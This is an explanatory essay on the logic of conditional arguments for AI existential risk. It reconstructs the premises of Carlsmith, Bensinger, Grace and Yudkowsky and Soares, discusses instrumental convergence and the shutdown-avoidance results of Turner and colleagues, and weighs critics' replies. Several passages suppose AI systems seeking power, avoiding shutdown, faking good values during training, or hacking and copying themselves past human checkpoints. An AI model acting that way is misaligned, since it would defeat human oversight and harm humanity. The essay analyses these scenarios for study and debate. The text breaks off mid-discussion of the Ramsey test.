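# Conditional arguments for existential risk from AI: their logical structure and how to check them for consistency

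## What a conditional argument about AI risk is

A conditional argument about AI risk is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence would kill or permanently disempower humanity if people built it under certain conditions. Philosophers and computer scientists have made such arguments since at least 2008, and they disagree about how much the arguments establish. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) reviewed the best-known ones and reported little consensus on the likelihood of disaster. A few writers expected human extinction by default, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10 percent, and others doubted that the risk was that large.

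Most of this disagreement is about facts, and only more knowledge of AI will settle it. Some of it is about which statements an argument depends on, whether one person can consistently accept all of them, and whether the conclusion follows from them. These are questions of logic, and anyone can check them without knowing how an AI system works.

### The parts of an argument

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, three philosophers, built their paper *AI Survival Stories* around an argument with two premises:

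- AI systems will become extremely powerful.
- If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
- Therefore, AI systems will destroy humanity.

The premises of an argument are the statements someone offers in support of another statement, the conclusion. Both must be sentences that can be true or false, so "Stop building these systems!" cannot be a premise, but "Governments will stop the building of these systems" can. Words such as "therefore" and "so" usually mark a conclusion, and words such as "since" and "because" usually mark a premise. But Magnus, Button and colleagues (2025) warn in *forall x*, a free logic textbook, that such words are no substitute for judgment in identifying premises and conclusions.

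The premise that begins with "if" is a conditional, a statement of the form "if A, then B", where A is the antecedent and B is the consequent. Someone who asserts a conditional is not thereby asserting A or B. For example, a person can be certain that extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity and also certain that nobody will ever build it. That person does not predict a catastrophe, and a journalist who reports that they do has left out the antecedent.

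In these arguments, an existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out humanity or permanently takes away its power over its own future. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "destroy humanity" in their premise to mean more than killing everyone. The phrase also covers a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover a world in which AI systems hold political control but people still run their private lives.

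A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Cappelen and his co-authors call a system "extremely powerful" if it has the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, and they think even a system of roughly human intelligence might have those.

Alignment is the task of giving an AI system goals compatible with human survival and control. Bales and colleagues recount a small failure of alignment in a video game. The designers wanted a program to win a boat race but rewarded it for points, so it steered in circles and collected points for as long as the game ran.

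### Validity and soundness

An argument is valid if there is no case in which its premises are all true and its conclusion is false. The two-premise argument is valid because it has the form "A; if A, then B; therefore B", which logicians call modus ponens. Every argument of this form is valid, whatever A and B are. A valid argument can have ridiculous premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a valid argument in which every toaster is made of gold, anything made of gold is a time machine, and so every toaster is a time machine.

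Here is one that is not:

- If governments halt AI research, humanity survives.
- Governments do not halt AI research.
- Therefore, humanity does not survive.

This argument fails because both premises could be true and the conclusion false. That would happen if research continued, the resulting systems turned out to be harmless, and people were still around in a thousand years. Such a situation is called a countermodel, and one is enough to show that the argument is invalid, even if the situation is unlikely.

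We can choose how far a countermodel may differ from the real world, and Magnus and colleagues show that this choice changes which arguments count as valid. Suppose a spaceship took six hours to reach Jupiter from a space station. It follows that the distance was under 14 billion kilometres, but only if every case has to obey the laws of physics. Otherwise, a ship that travels faster than light would be a countermodel. Logicians who judge validity by form alone set aside physics and even the meanings of words, so they treat "Superintelligence arrives in 2035, therefore it arrives before 2040" as incomplete until someone adds the premise that 2035 comes before 2040. Arguments about AI rely on many unstated premises of this sort, and some of them are far less certain than that one.

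A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true, so its conclusion is also true. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against rejecting a conclusion merely because one argument for it is flawed. Refuting an argument for AI catastrophe therefore removes one reason to expect catastrophe without providing a reason to expect survival.

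Many good arguments are not logically valid and are not meant to be. For example, it has snowed in Calgary every winter so far, so it will snow there this winter. This inference is reasonable, but the premise could be true even if no snow fell this winter. Much of the evidence about AI is of this kind, and Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments they review as attempts to show that a conclusion is plausible, not to prove it. Such an argument can still be made valid by adding a premise. With the premise "If it has snowed every winter so far, it will snow this winter", the conclusion about Calgary follows strictly. This does not make the forecast more certain, but it states the uncertain step explicitly, so people can examine and dispute it.

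### Three questions about the premises

A set of sentences is consistent if all its members could be true together. Magnus and colleagues, who call this property joint possibility, give a two-sentence example of its absence:

- Jane's only brother is shorter than her.
- Jane's only brother is taller than her.

Each sentence is ordinary by itself. We can tell that they are not both true without measuring the brother, but we would have to measure him to find out which one is true, if either is.

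A conflict can also arise only when three or more claims are combined. In another of the textbook's examples, a wild animal park has at least four giraffes, the park has no more than two Martians, and every giraffe in the park is a Martian. Any two of these claims could be true together, but not all three. A reader who compares premises only in pairs will miss such a conflict.

Consistency, validity and truth give three questions to put to an argument. Can the premises all be true? Does the conclusion follow from them? Are the premises in fact true? The answers come in several combinations:

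| Argument | Can the premises all be true? | Does the conclusion follow? | Are the premises true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time machine; so all toasters are time machines | Yes | Yes | No |
| London is in England; Beijing is in China; so Paris is in France | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems will become extremely powerful; if they do, they will destroy humanity; so they will destroy humanity | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
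| Jane's only brother is shorter than her; he is taller than her; so superintelligence arrives in 2030 | No | Yes | No |

The argument about Paris, also from the textbook, is invalid even though its premises and conclusion are all true. If Paris left France, the conclusion would be false, but the premises about London and Beijing would still be true.

If all the premises are true, they are consistent, because the real world is a case in which they all hold. A proof of inconsistency therefore shows that at least one premise is false, though it doesn't by itself show which one. A proof of consistency shows only that the premises could all be true together, as those of the toaster argument could.

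### Why anything follows from a contradiction

The "Yes" beside Jane's brother and the arrival of superintelligence is correct, though it looks like a mistake. An argument is invalid only if there is a possible case where its premises are true and its conclusion is false. If the premises can never all be true together, no such case exists, so the argument is valid whatever its conclusion.

Readers who suspect a trick of definition can get to the same place in small steps. Take two premises that contradict each other outright.

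1. Superintelligence arrives before 2035. (premise)
2. Superintelligence does not arrive before 2035. (premise)
3. Superintelligence arrives before 2035, or AI destroys humanity. (from line 1, because an "or" statement is true whenever at least one side of it is)
4. AI destroys humanity. (from lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out the other side)

The last step rules out one of two possibilities and infers the other, as a detective does who knows that either the butler or the gardener did it and then clears the butler. The derivation works equally well if "AI never harms anybody" replaces "AI destroys humanity" in lines 3 and 4. A contradictory set of premises about AI therefore supports catastrophe no more than it supports perfect safety.

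According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons found this derivation in the twelfth century, but the principle behind it became standard only with the mathematical logic of the late nineteenth century. Some logicians still reject the principle and work with paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not entail every sentence. They have a fair point about how people reason. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, electrons orbited without giving off energy, but Maxwell's equations, which were also part of the theory, implied that they must give it off. Physicists did not conclude from this contradiction that every claim about electrons was true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* distinguishes an inconsistent theory, which may deserve repair, from an absurd one, in which every sentence holds.

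A forecaster with two conflicting beliefs about AI is usually in Bohr's position, and the conflict doesn't make everything they think worthless. But paraconsistent logic doesn't rescue their argument. Unless some contradictions are true, at least one of the premises is false and the argument is unsound. A few philosophers accept that some contradictions are true, often citing the sentence "This sentence is not true", but a contradiction about when a machine will arrive is a much less plausible candidate.

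### Conditional probability

People who discuss AI risk seldom hold a premise to be simply true or false. They give it a probability, and a conditional then calls for a conditional probability: the probability of B on the supposition that A is the case. Its definition is

P(B given A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A),

provided that the probability of A is not zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster considers 100 equally likely futures. In 40 of them somebody builds superintelligence by 2035, and 10 of those 40 end in an existential catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe given superintelligence by 2035 is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percent. The probability that both happen is 10 ÷ 100, or 10 percent. If 2 of the remaining 60 futures also end in catastrophe, the overall probability of catastrophe is 12 percent. The reverse conditional probability, that superintelligence came by 2035 given that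 a catastrophe happened, is 10 ÷ 12, or about 83 percent.

All four figures describe the same forecast. A headline that attributed a "25 percent chance of doom" to this forecaster would roughly double their actual estimate.

### The running example

The following small premise set is a running example. Its numbers are invented and predict nothing.

- (1) Building superintelligence takes at most nine more years from 2026, and the work does not stop, so somebody builds it by 2035.
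- (2) A working alignment method takes at least fifteen more years, so it is ready in 2041 at the earliest.
- (3) Nobody builds superintelligence before such a method is ready.

Sentence (1) is about how hard superintelligence is to build. It puts an upper limit on the work that remains, so it is as consistent with superintelligence in 2028 as in 2035. The clause about the work not stopping is a separate claim, and the date depends on it, because nine years of work with long interruptions could take thirty calendar years.

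Sentence (2) puts a lower limit on the time until an alignment method arrives, so a method that arrives in 2080 would also be consistent with it.

Sentence (3) is a claim about which of two things comes first, without a date or duration. It is also a statement about what people will do, so it is true or false like any other premise. "Nobody should build superintelligence before such a method is ready" is advice, and it would not become false if somebody ignored it.

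None of the three sentences mentions a catastrophe. An argument for catastrophe would need a bridge premise, a conditional that links claims like these to the outcome, such as "If somebody builds superintelligence before a working alignment method is ready, an existential catastrophe follows". Checking whether (1), (2) and (3) can all be true together requires neither that conditional nor any evidence about AI.

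## How the premises about timing, building and alignment fit together

The three sentences of the running example are premises of kinds that recur in published arguments. Sentence (1) is a build-difficulty premise, a claim about how much work, insight or money it takes to build superintelligence. Sentence (2) is an alignment premise, a claim about how hard alignment is. Sentence (3) is a timing premise, a claim about when superintelligence arrives or what it comes before or after. Published arguments also have a bridge premise, which authors often divide into several steps.

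### The main arguments, premise by premise

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises about the period up to 2070. They concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they can predict what would follow from gaining power over people.

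1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
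5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Every premise after the first is conditional on the ones before it, so premise 4 is a claim about what happens if premises 1 to 3 are true. Premise 1 combines timing with build difficulty. Premise 2 concerns whether people will build such systems once they can, which the running example covered with the clause about the work not stopping. Premise 3 is the alignment premise, and premises 4 to 6 form the bridge.

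Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlined the case as she knew it from many conversations, before listing the holes in it:

- If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
- If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems aim at will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
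- If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

All three begin with "if", and none of them implies that anybody will build such a system. The outline has no premise about timing or about how hard such a system is to build, so its conclusion is also a conditional.

The philosopher David Chalmers once asked for the argument for AI catastrophe with explicit premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, answered with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and Bensinger means a system with the mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as a human. His premises have names:

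- **Instrumental pressures:** Without alignment breakthroughs, AGI systems that understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake will want to kill all humans if they can.
- **Value loading:** Without alignment breakthroughs, AGI systems will not value human survival for its own sake.
- **High Early Capabilities:** Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will scale early AGI systems until they understand their situation and are able to kill all humans.
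- **Conditional Ruin:** If such breakthroughs very probably will not come before the invention of AGI, then, given the claims above, early AGI will very probably kill all humans.
- **Inadequacy:** Such breakthroughs very probably will not come before the invention of AGI.

Bensinger warns that people came to expect catastrophe by weighing many pieces of evidence, and that nobody got there through a neat deduction like this one. The list is meant to help them find out where they disagree.

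Two other members of MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a general audience. The book's full conditional claim is narrower than its title. As quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), it is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI.

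Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this claim in steps. Engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them, because training adjusts billions of numbers whose combined effect nobody can work out by inspecting them. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals. These goals will differ from the ones the developers intended, much as evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced but left them with a craving for ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people and would win any conflict with them.

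| Argument | Timing | Build difficulty | Alignment | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | Within a few thousand years | AI systems will become extremely powerful | No separate premise | If they do, they will destroy humanity |
| Carlsmith | By 2070 | APS systems will be feasible, and there will be strong incentives to build them | Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | Power-seeking does great damage, then disempowers humanity, which is a catastrophe |
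| Grace | None | None | Goal-directed systems will probably have bad goals | Systems will probably be goal-directed, and bad goals will very likely make the future bad |
| Bensinger | No breakthrough comes before AGI | Early AGI will reach dangerous capabilities | Value loading and averting instrumental pressures are both hard | Conditional Ruin |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | At some point | Companies are trying, and physics does not forbid it | Current techniques cannot give a superintelligence the intended goals | A superintelligence with strange goals kills everyone |

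### Order matters more than dates

Carlsmith is the only one of these writers to name a year. He chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were true, and he adds that the main arguments do not require the systems to arrive in any particular period. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, gives a version of the power-seeking argument in which the only indication of timing is the phrase "in the not-too-distant future".

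The decisive timing claim is usually about whether superintelligence or a working alignment method comes first. The bridge premise suggested for the running example is that catastrophe follows if superintelligence comes first. This premise applies if superintelligence arrives in 2035 and the alignment method in 2041, and it still applies if both arrive fifty years later. It no longer applies if superintelligence arrives in 2035 but the alignment method arrives in 2034.

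Inadequacy is a claim of this kind, and whether it is true depends on what "before" means. Bensinger counts AGI as invented once a developer correctly recognises that it could build a working system within a year, and "early" AGI is whatever developers build in the five years after that. An alignment breakthrough could therefore come after the invention but before anyone switches on a system. Inadequacy would still be true, and Conditional Ruin would still imply that early AGI very probably kills everyone. This makes Conditional Ruin a stronger claim than it first appears.

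Yudkowsky and Soares express the order of events through qualifiers that limit their conditional to a superintelligence built with roughly today's techniques and understanding. The prediction that people will in fact die also requires the premise that somebody will build superintelligence before techniques and understanding improve enough. The book's thesis alone could be true in a world where everyone survives.

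### Harder than what?

The alignment problem can be very hard without being dangerous, because the danger depends on how hard it is compared with building superintelligence. If an alignment method takes sixty years of work and superintelligence takes a hundred, the method is ready first.

Carlsmith's premise 3 says that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones, and that the misaligned ones look good enough to deploy. The premise needs both parts. If aligned systems were no harder to build, developers would have little reason to choose misaligned ones, and if misaligned systems visibly misbehaved before release, few companies would deploy them. Grace reports a similar reason for expecting AI systems to have bad goals, which is that useful and safe goals appear hard to find, while goals that are useful for a while and disastrous later appear easy to find. For example, an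 AI system whose sole objective was to maximise a company's revenue might enrich the company for some time before it had enough influence to do serious harm.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, explains how a difference in difficulty can affect which kind of superintelligence comes first. An aligned superintelligence requires solving two problems, how to build it and how to align it, while a harmful one requires solving only the first. In a race, the team that skips alignment may therefore finish sooner. He cites the precedent of nuclear fusion, which physicists used in the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s but still have not turned into a practical source of electricity.

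Still, the claims about difficulty and order don't imply each other. Developers who face a much harder alignment problem could agree to wait until they have solved it. Alignment might also take only five years of work, but people might not start on it until superintelligence exists. To infer the order from the difficulty, an argument needs a premise about what people will do, such as Carlsmith's premise about incentives or McAleese's premise about a race.

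### Forecasts, and whether later is safer

Dates still matter because they affect how much time remains for alignment research. Carlsmith notes that they also affect how much we can learn from present-day systems about the dangerous ones.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. In *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to extinction risk, MIRI could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 for the first general AI system; in 2022 McAleese had cited a Metaculus forecast of 2041 for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

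Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute used a demanding standard, asking about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Neither Metaculus nor the institute was forecasting superintelligence in these questions, so to use their dates in the running example we need another premise about how long it takes to get from general AI to superintelligence.

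Delaying superintelligence could raise or lower total risk. McAleese distinguishes state risks from step risks. State risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, accumulate for as long as people remain vulnerable to them. Step risks, such as the arrival of superintelligence, come with a single event. Delay gives alignment researchers more time, but it also prolongs people's exposure to dangers that an aligned superintelligence might remove. A year's delay therefore lowers total risk only if it reduces the risk from superintelligence by more than it raises all the other risks combined.

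McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that fifty years of research would bring this close to zero. On those figures, each year of delay removes about one percentage point of risk. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 points a year, so if they were the only other danger, delay would clearly be worthwhile. It is harder to weigh delay against dangers that people create, especially through future technologies such as synthetic biology. McAleese stresses that all these numbers are rough. A forecaster who thinks alignment research is making no progress should expect no benefit from delay, unless the extra time serves some other purpose.

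### Removing a premise

To find out what a premise contributes, we can delete it and look for a countermodel to the argument that remains.

In Carlsmith's argument, the conclusion doesn't follow if any premise is removed. Without the premise about incentives, people could know how to build APS systems but not build them. Without the alignment premise, safe systems could turn out to be as easy to build as dangerous ones, and people could deploy only the safe ones. Without premise 5, AI systems could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage before people shut them down and recover. Some philosophers would reject premise 6, that humanity's permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, for instance because humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

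Deleting the first premise instead turns the forecast into a warning, because the other five premises still describe what would happen if APS systems became feasible. Grace's outline is already a warning of this kind, so someone who rejects every published forecast of timing can still accept it.

Bensinger's argument needs Conditional Ruin, even though it seems the easiest premise to drop, because Bensinger asserts three other claims only "as a strong default". The claims are that, without alignment breakthroughs, the systems want to kill people, do not value human survival and have the power to act. Suppose that each claim fails in two cases out of ten, and that no two fail in the same case. All three then hold in only four cases out of ten, so the catastrophe is no longer very likely. Conditional Ruin is the further assumption that the defaults are strong enough in combination to make the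 catastrophe very likely.

### Four survival stories

Denying a premise commits us to a different future, whereas deleting it only leaves open whether it is true. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne classify the ways humanity could survive by which premise of their argument is false. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Either AI systems never become extremely powerful, or they do and humanity survives anyway. The classification divides each of these possibilities in two.

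| Survival story | What happens | Premise it contradicts | Main challenge to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI systems will become extremely powerful | Rapid recent progress, with much talent and money behind it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | AI systems will become extremely powerful | The whole world has to agree, though each party gains by continuing |
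| Alignment | The goals of AI systems keep them from destroying humanity | If they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity | Scarce resources and human attempts to control AI lead to conflict |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | If they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity | More powerful systems require more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits |

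The division into two covers every possible future as a matter of logic, but the division into four is a claim about which futures are likely, and it leaves some out. For example, Kraus suggests that billions of capable AI agents might exist by the time a superintelligence emerges, and that they might stop it from taking over. Humanity could then survive a superintelligence with hostile goals that no human had detected.

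The stories also have to hold for a few thousand years, the period the authors consider. Some critics argue that today's methods cannot produce AI that plans well, or that developers will run out of human-written text to train on. The authors reply that such obstacles may matter for decades but are unlikely to matter for millennia. A barrier just short of superintelligence would not be enough either, because millions of human-level systems in control of much of the economy and its weapons could also cause a catastrophe.

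A ban would have to be just as durable. The paper describes three ways to get one: people might decide on reflection that the technology is too dangerous, AI systems might persuade them of this, or accidents might frighten them into a ban. But small accidents are unlikely to convince the world, and accidents large enough to do so are less likely to happen. The third sentence of the running example combines two of the stories, because developers hold back as they would under a ban, but only until an alignment method is ready.

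### From conflict to destruction

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that the authors have not seriously challenged the alignment story. The authors expect AI systems to promote some people's welfare over others', and so to come into conflict with humans. Svarc replies that nation-states also have long-term goals, favour their own citizens and fight one another, yet these facts alone give us little reason to think that nation-states will destroy humanity. To expect that, we would need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and leaders with a motive to use them.

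Svarc also objects to their evidence that current training methods fail. They cite a collection of cases in which AI systems learned the wrong goal, but the researchers who compiled it had designed many of the cases to produce that result, and warned that these reveal little about how often it happens in practice. In one case, a model asks an unnecessary question before doing a sum. Svarc accepts that better evidence may exist, but argues that somebody still has to show how such failures would lead to destruction.

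Much of the dispute is about instrumental convergence, the thesis that some intermediate aims, such as gaining power, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of this thesis tend to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** Certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
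- **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last claim supports the inference to catastrophe, and the others do not imply that claim. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

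The usual informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will deploy misaligned systems and that misaligned systems will seek power. Thorstad objects that "misaligned" covers too much. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity. In one real case, researchers rewarded an AI agent for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but does not think they come close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires.

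There is also a mathematical argument, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or enter a room, from which it can reach either of two others. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. In four of them, the agent must enter the room to get the highest reward. In this sense, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown.

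Thorstad raises three objections. First, resistance to shutdown explains why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Second, designers could replace the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of many harmless states in which an agent only counts sheep. With five such states against the two in the room, a Dreamland state would have the highest reward in five-sevenths of the orderings. Either designers can remove the danger this easily, or a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland as another form of shutdown, in which case counting states does not predict its behaviour. Third, an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. A man who helps an old lady across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Most rearrangements of his values would favour one of those crimes, but it doesn't follow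 that he came close to committing one.

MIRI answered some of this in earlier writings. Bensinger agrees that his argument requires a catastrophic form of instrumental convergence, not just the ordinary form. He expects the catastrophic form because humans use resources and could interfere with an AI system's plans, so a system whose goals don't specifically include human welfare will usually have reason to kill everyone if it can do so easily and reliably. Thorstad also reports that the language model GPT-4o, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to give people tumours for research. MIRI had already argued that a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values.

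Thorstad and Bensinger could both be right about the agents they describe. Thorstad's would-be bank robber holds back because he cares about other people, while Bensinger's claim is about systems that do not. The remaining question is whether developers will manage to build systems that care enough about people, which is the subject of the alignment premise. A critic who rejects the bridge on the grounds that AI systems will have decent values is therefore rejecting the alignment premise.

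Grace's doubts go further, because they apply even to systems that do not care about people. The usual arguments for expecting goal-directed AI may not all be about the same property. Companies want systems that get things done, but a system can reliably tidy a house by following a huge number of fixed responses, without looking for new ways to make houses tidier. Such a system has no reason to take over the world, even if it places no value on human life. MIRI replies that solving problems over long periods is essentially the same thing as goal-directed behaviour, because plans keep going wrong and the system has to find a way around each obstacle. The disagreement is about how much persistence valuable work requires, and whether that much persistence is dangerous.

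Grace also questions how closely an AI system's values have to match ours. Humans disagree, so some difference must be tolerable, but nobody has shown how much. Programs that learn to draw faces from examples seldom leave out the nose, and she suspects that systems trained on human values would also make only small errors. But she accepts that this would not be reassuring if a system only pretended to have the right values during training.

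### The case against worrying about extinction

Critics of these arguments rely on unstated premises too. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed three arguments common in the media in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They found little academic work of this kind, with exceptions such as Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon's objection that two standard premises do not fit together.

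The distraction argument has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The conclusion is that talk of existential risk does distract from present harm. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if premise 1 were true. They concede some distraction is possible. But even a sound version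 of this argument would not count against the arguments for catastrophe, because a danger can be real and still receive too much attention.

The argument from human frailty concerns carelessness, bias, malice and other weaknesses of the people who design, use and regulate AI:

1. AI poses an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
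3. Therefore, they can reduce the risk in this way.
4. They have other good reasons to reduce these frailties.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover.

It follows that there is little such need. Swoboda and colleagues answer premise 1 with the example of researchers who work separately and sensibly, but whose results are dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that a failure to coordinate is also a frailty, but then almost any harm from technology involves frailty, and the premise becomes uninformative. Premise 5 is also doubtful, because people may need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which frailties matter. Nor does the argument weaken the alignment premise, since carelessness could be why nobody solves alignment in time.

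The checkpoints argument is the only one of the three that contradicts a prediction of catastrophe directly:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, the loss of human control over the resources it runs on, a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and people's ability to shut it down.
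3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. Swoboda and colleagues give little weight to checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists. By definition it would surpass humans at planning and persuasion, so they expect it to obtain resources by itself, gain access to weapons by hacking and copy itself before anyone could switch it off. This reply assumes that superior intelligence would give it enough power to do all that, which Kraus disputes. Tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories, and cheaper AI models that monitor the powerful ones, could make each of those steps harder.

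The checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising, but it depends on people recognising a dangerous system in advance and agreeing not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined. The conclusion that people *can* prevent a catastrophe is consistent with the prediction that they will not. In the psychologist Steven Pinker's version of the argument, the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that without giving up any of their premises, since they want governments to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence.

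## What "if" means in these arguments

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies. Philosophers disagree about whether this claim would be true if nobody ever built one, because they disagree about what "if" means. Their accounts of "if" also differ on which claims about AI contradict each other and which conclusions follow from them.

In the examples below, "it" is superintelligence, and for simplicity there are only two outcomes: everyone dies or humanity survives.

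### The material conditional

On the simplest account, a conditional is false if its antecedent is true and its consequent is false, and true otherwise. Logicians call this the material conditional, and Gottlob Frege made it part of his logic in 1879. On this reading, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" means the same as "Either nobody builds it or everyone dies".

| Does anyone build it? | Does everyone die? | "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | "If anyone builds it, humanity survives" |
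|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | False |
| Yes | No | False | True |
| No | Yes | True | True |
| No | No | True | True |

In the last two rows nobody builds it, and both conditionals are true for that reason alone, which is called vacuous truth. In *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false* (IABIED is short for the book's title), Kendiukhov (2025) complains that critics confuse the soundness of the book's arguments with the truth of its title. The material conditional gives an extreme case of this difference, since it makes the title true even if every argument in the book is wrong, as long as nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

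Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) illustrates a good argument for this account with two balls in a bag. If you know only that at least one is red, you can conclude that if the first isn't red, the second is. Similarly, someone who learns that the second row of the table won't happen can conclude, without knowing anything else about AI, that if anyone builds it, everyone dies.

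Reading "if" as a material conditional causes problems when people are unsure. Suppose a sceptic is 90 percent confident that nobody will build superintelligence. She gives a 9 percent chance to somebody building it and humanity surviving, and a 1 percent chance to somebody building it and everyone dying. She rejects the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because she thinks survival is nine times as likely as death if anyone builds it. But the material conditional is false only in the 9 percent case, so on this reading she should be 91 percent confident that the title is true. If she came to doubt even more that anyone will build superintelligence, but still thought survival nine times as likely as death if someone did, she would have to be even more confident in the title.

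Defenders of the material conditional reply that a statement can be true and still be misleading. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that if you know John is in the pub, "He's in the pub or the library" is true but would mislead anyone looking for him. Grice thought the same of "If he's not in the pub, he's in the library". *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) attributes the appearance of paradox to cognitive biases. These replies might explain why the sceptic wouldn't say that everyone dies if anyone builds it, but they don't explain why she doesn't believe it, and her opinion doesn't seem irrational.

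Jackson (1979) also defended the material conditional, but he added that people may assert one only if their belief in it is robust, meaning that they would keep it if they learned that the antecedent was true. The sceptic's belief is not robust, because if she learned that somebody was about to build superintelligence, she would stop believing that either nobody builds it or everyone dies. But some reasonable conditionals fail this test too. One example is "If an AI system is deceiving us perfectly, we will never find out". Anyone who learned that an AI system was deceiving us perfectly would have to give up this conditional. Jackson later defined robustness as a high probability of the consequent given the antecedent, and a rival account is based on that same probability.

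### Supposing that someone builds it

In 1929 Frank Ramsey suggested that when two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, they add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. To apply it to the book's title, the sceptic sets aside the 90 percent of futures in which nobody builds superintelligence. Everyone dies in 10 percent of the remaining futures, so her confidence in the title should be 10 percent rather than 91 percent.

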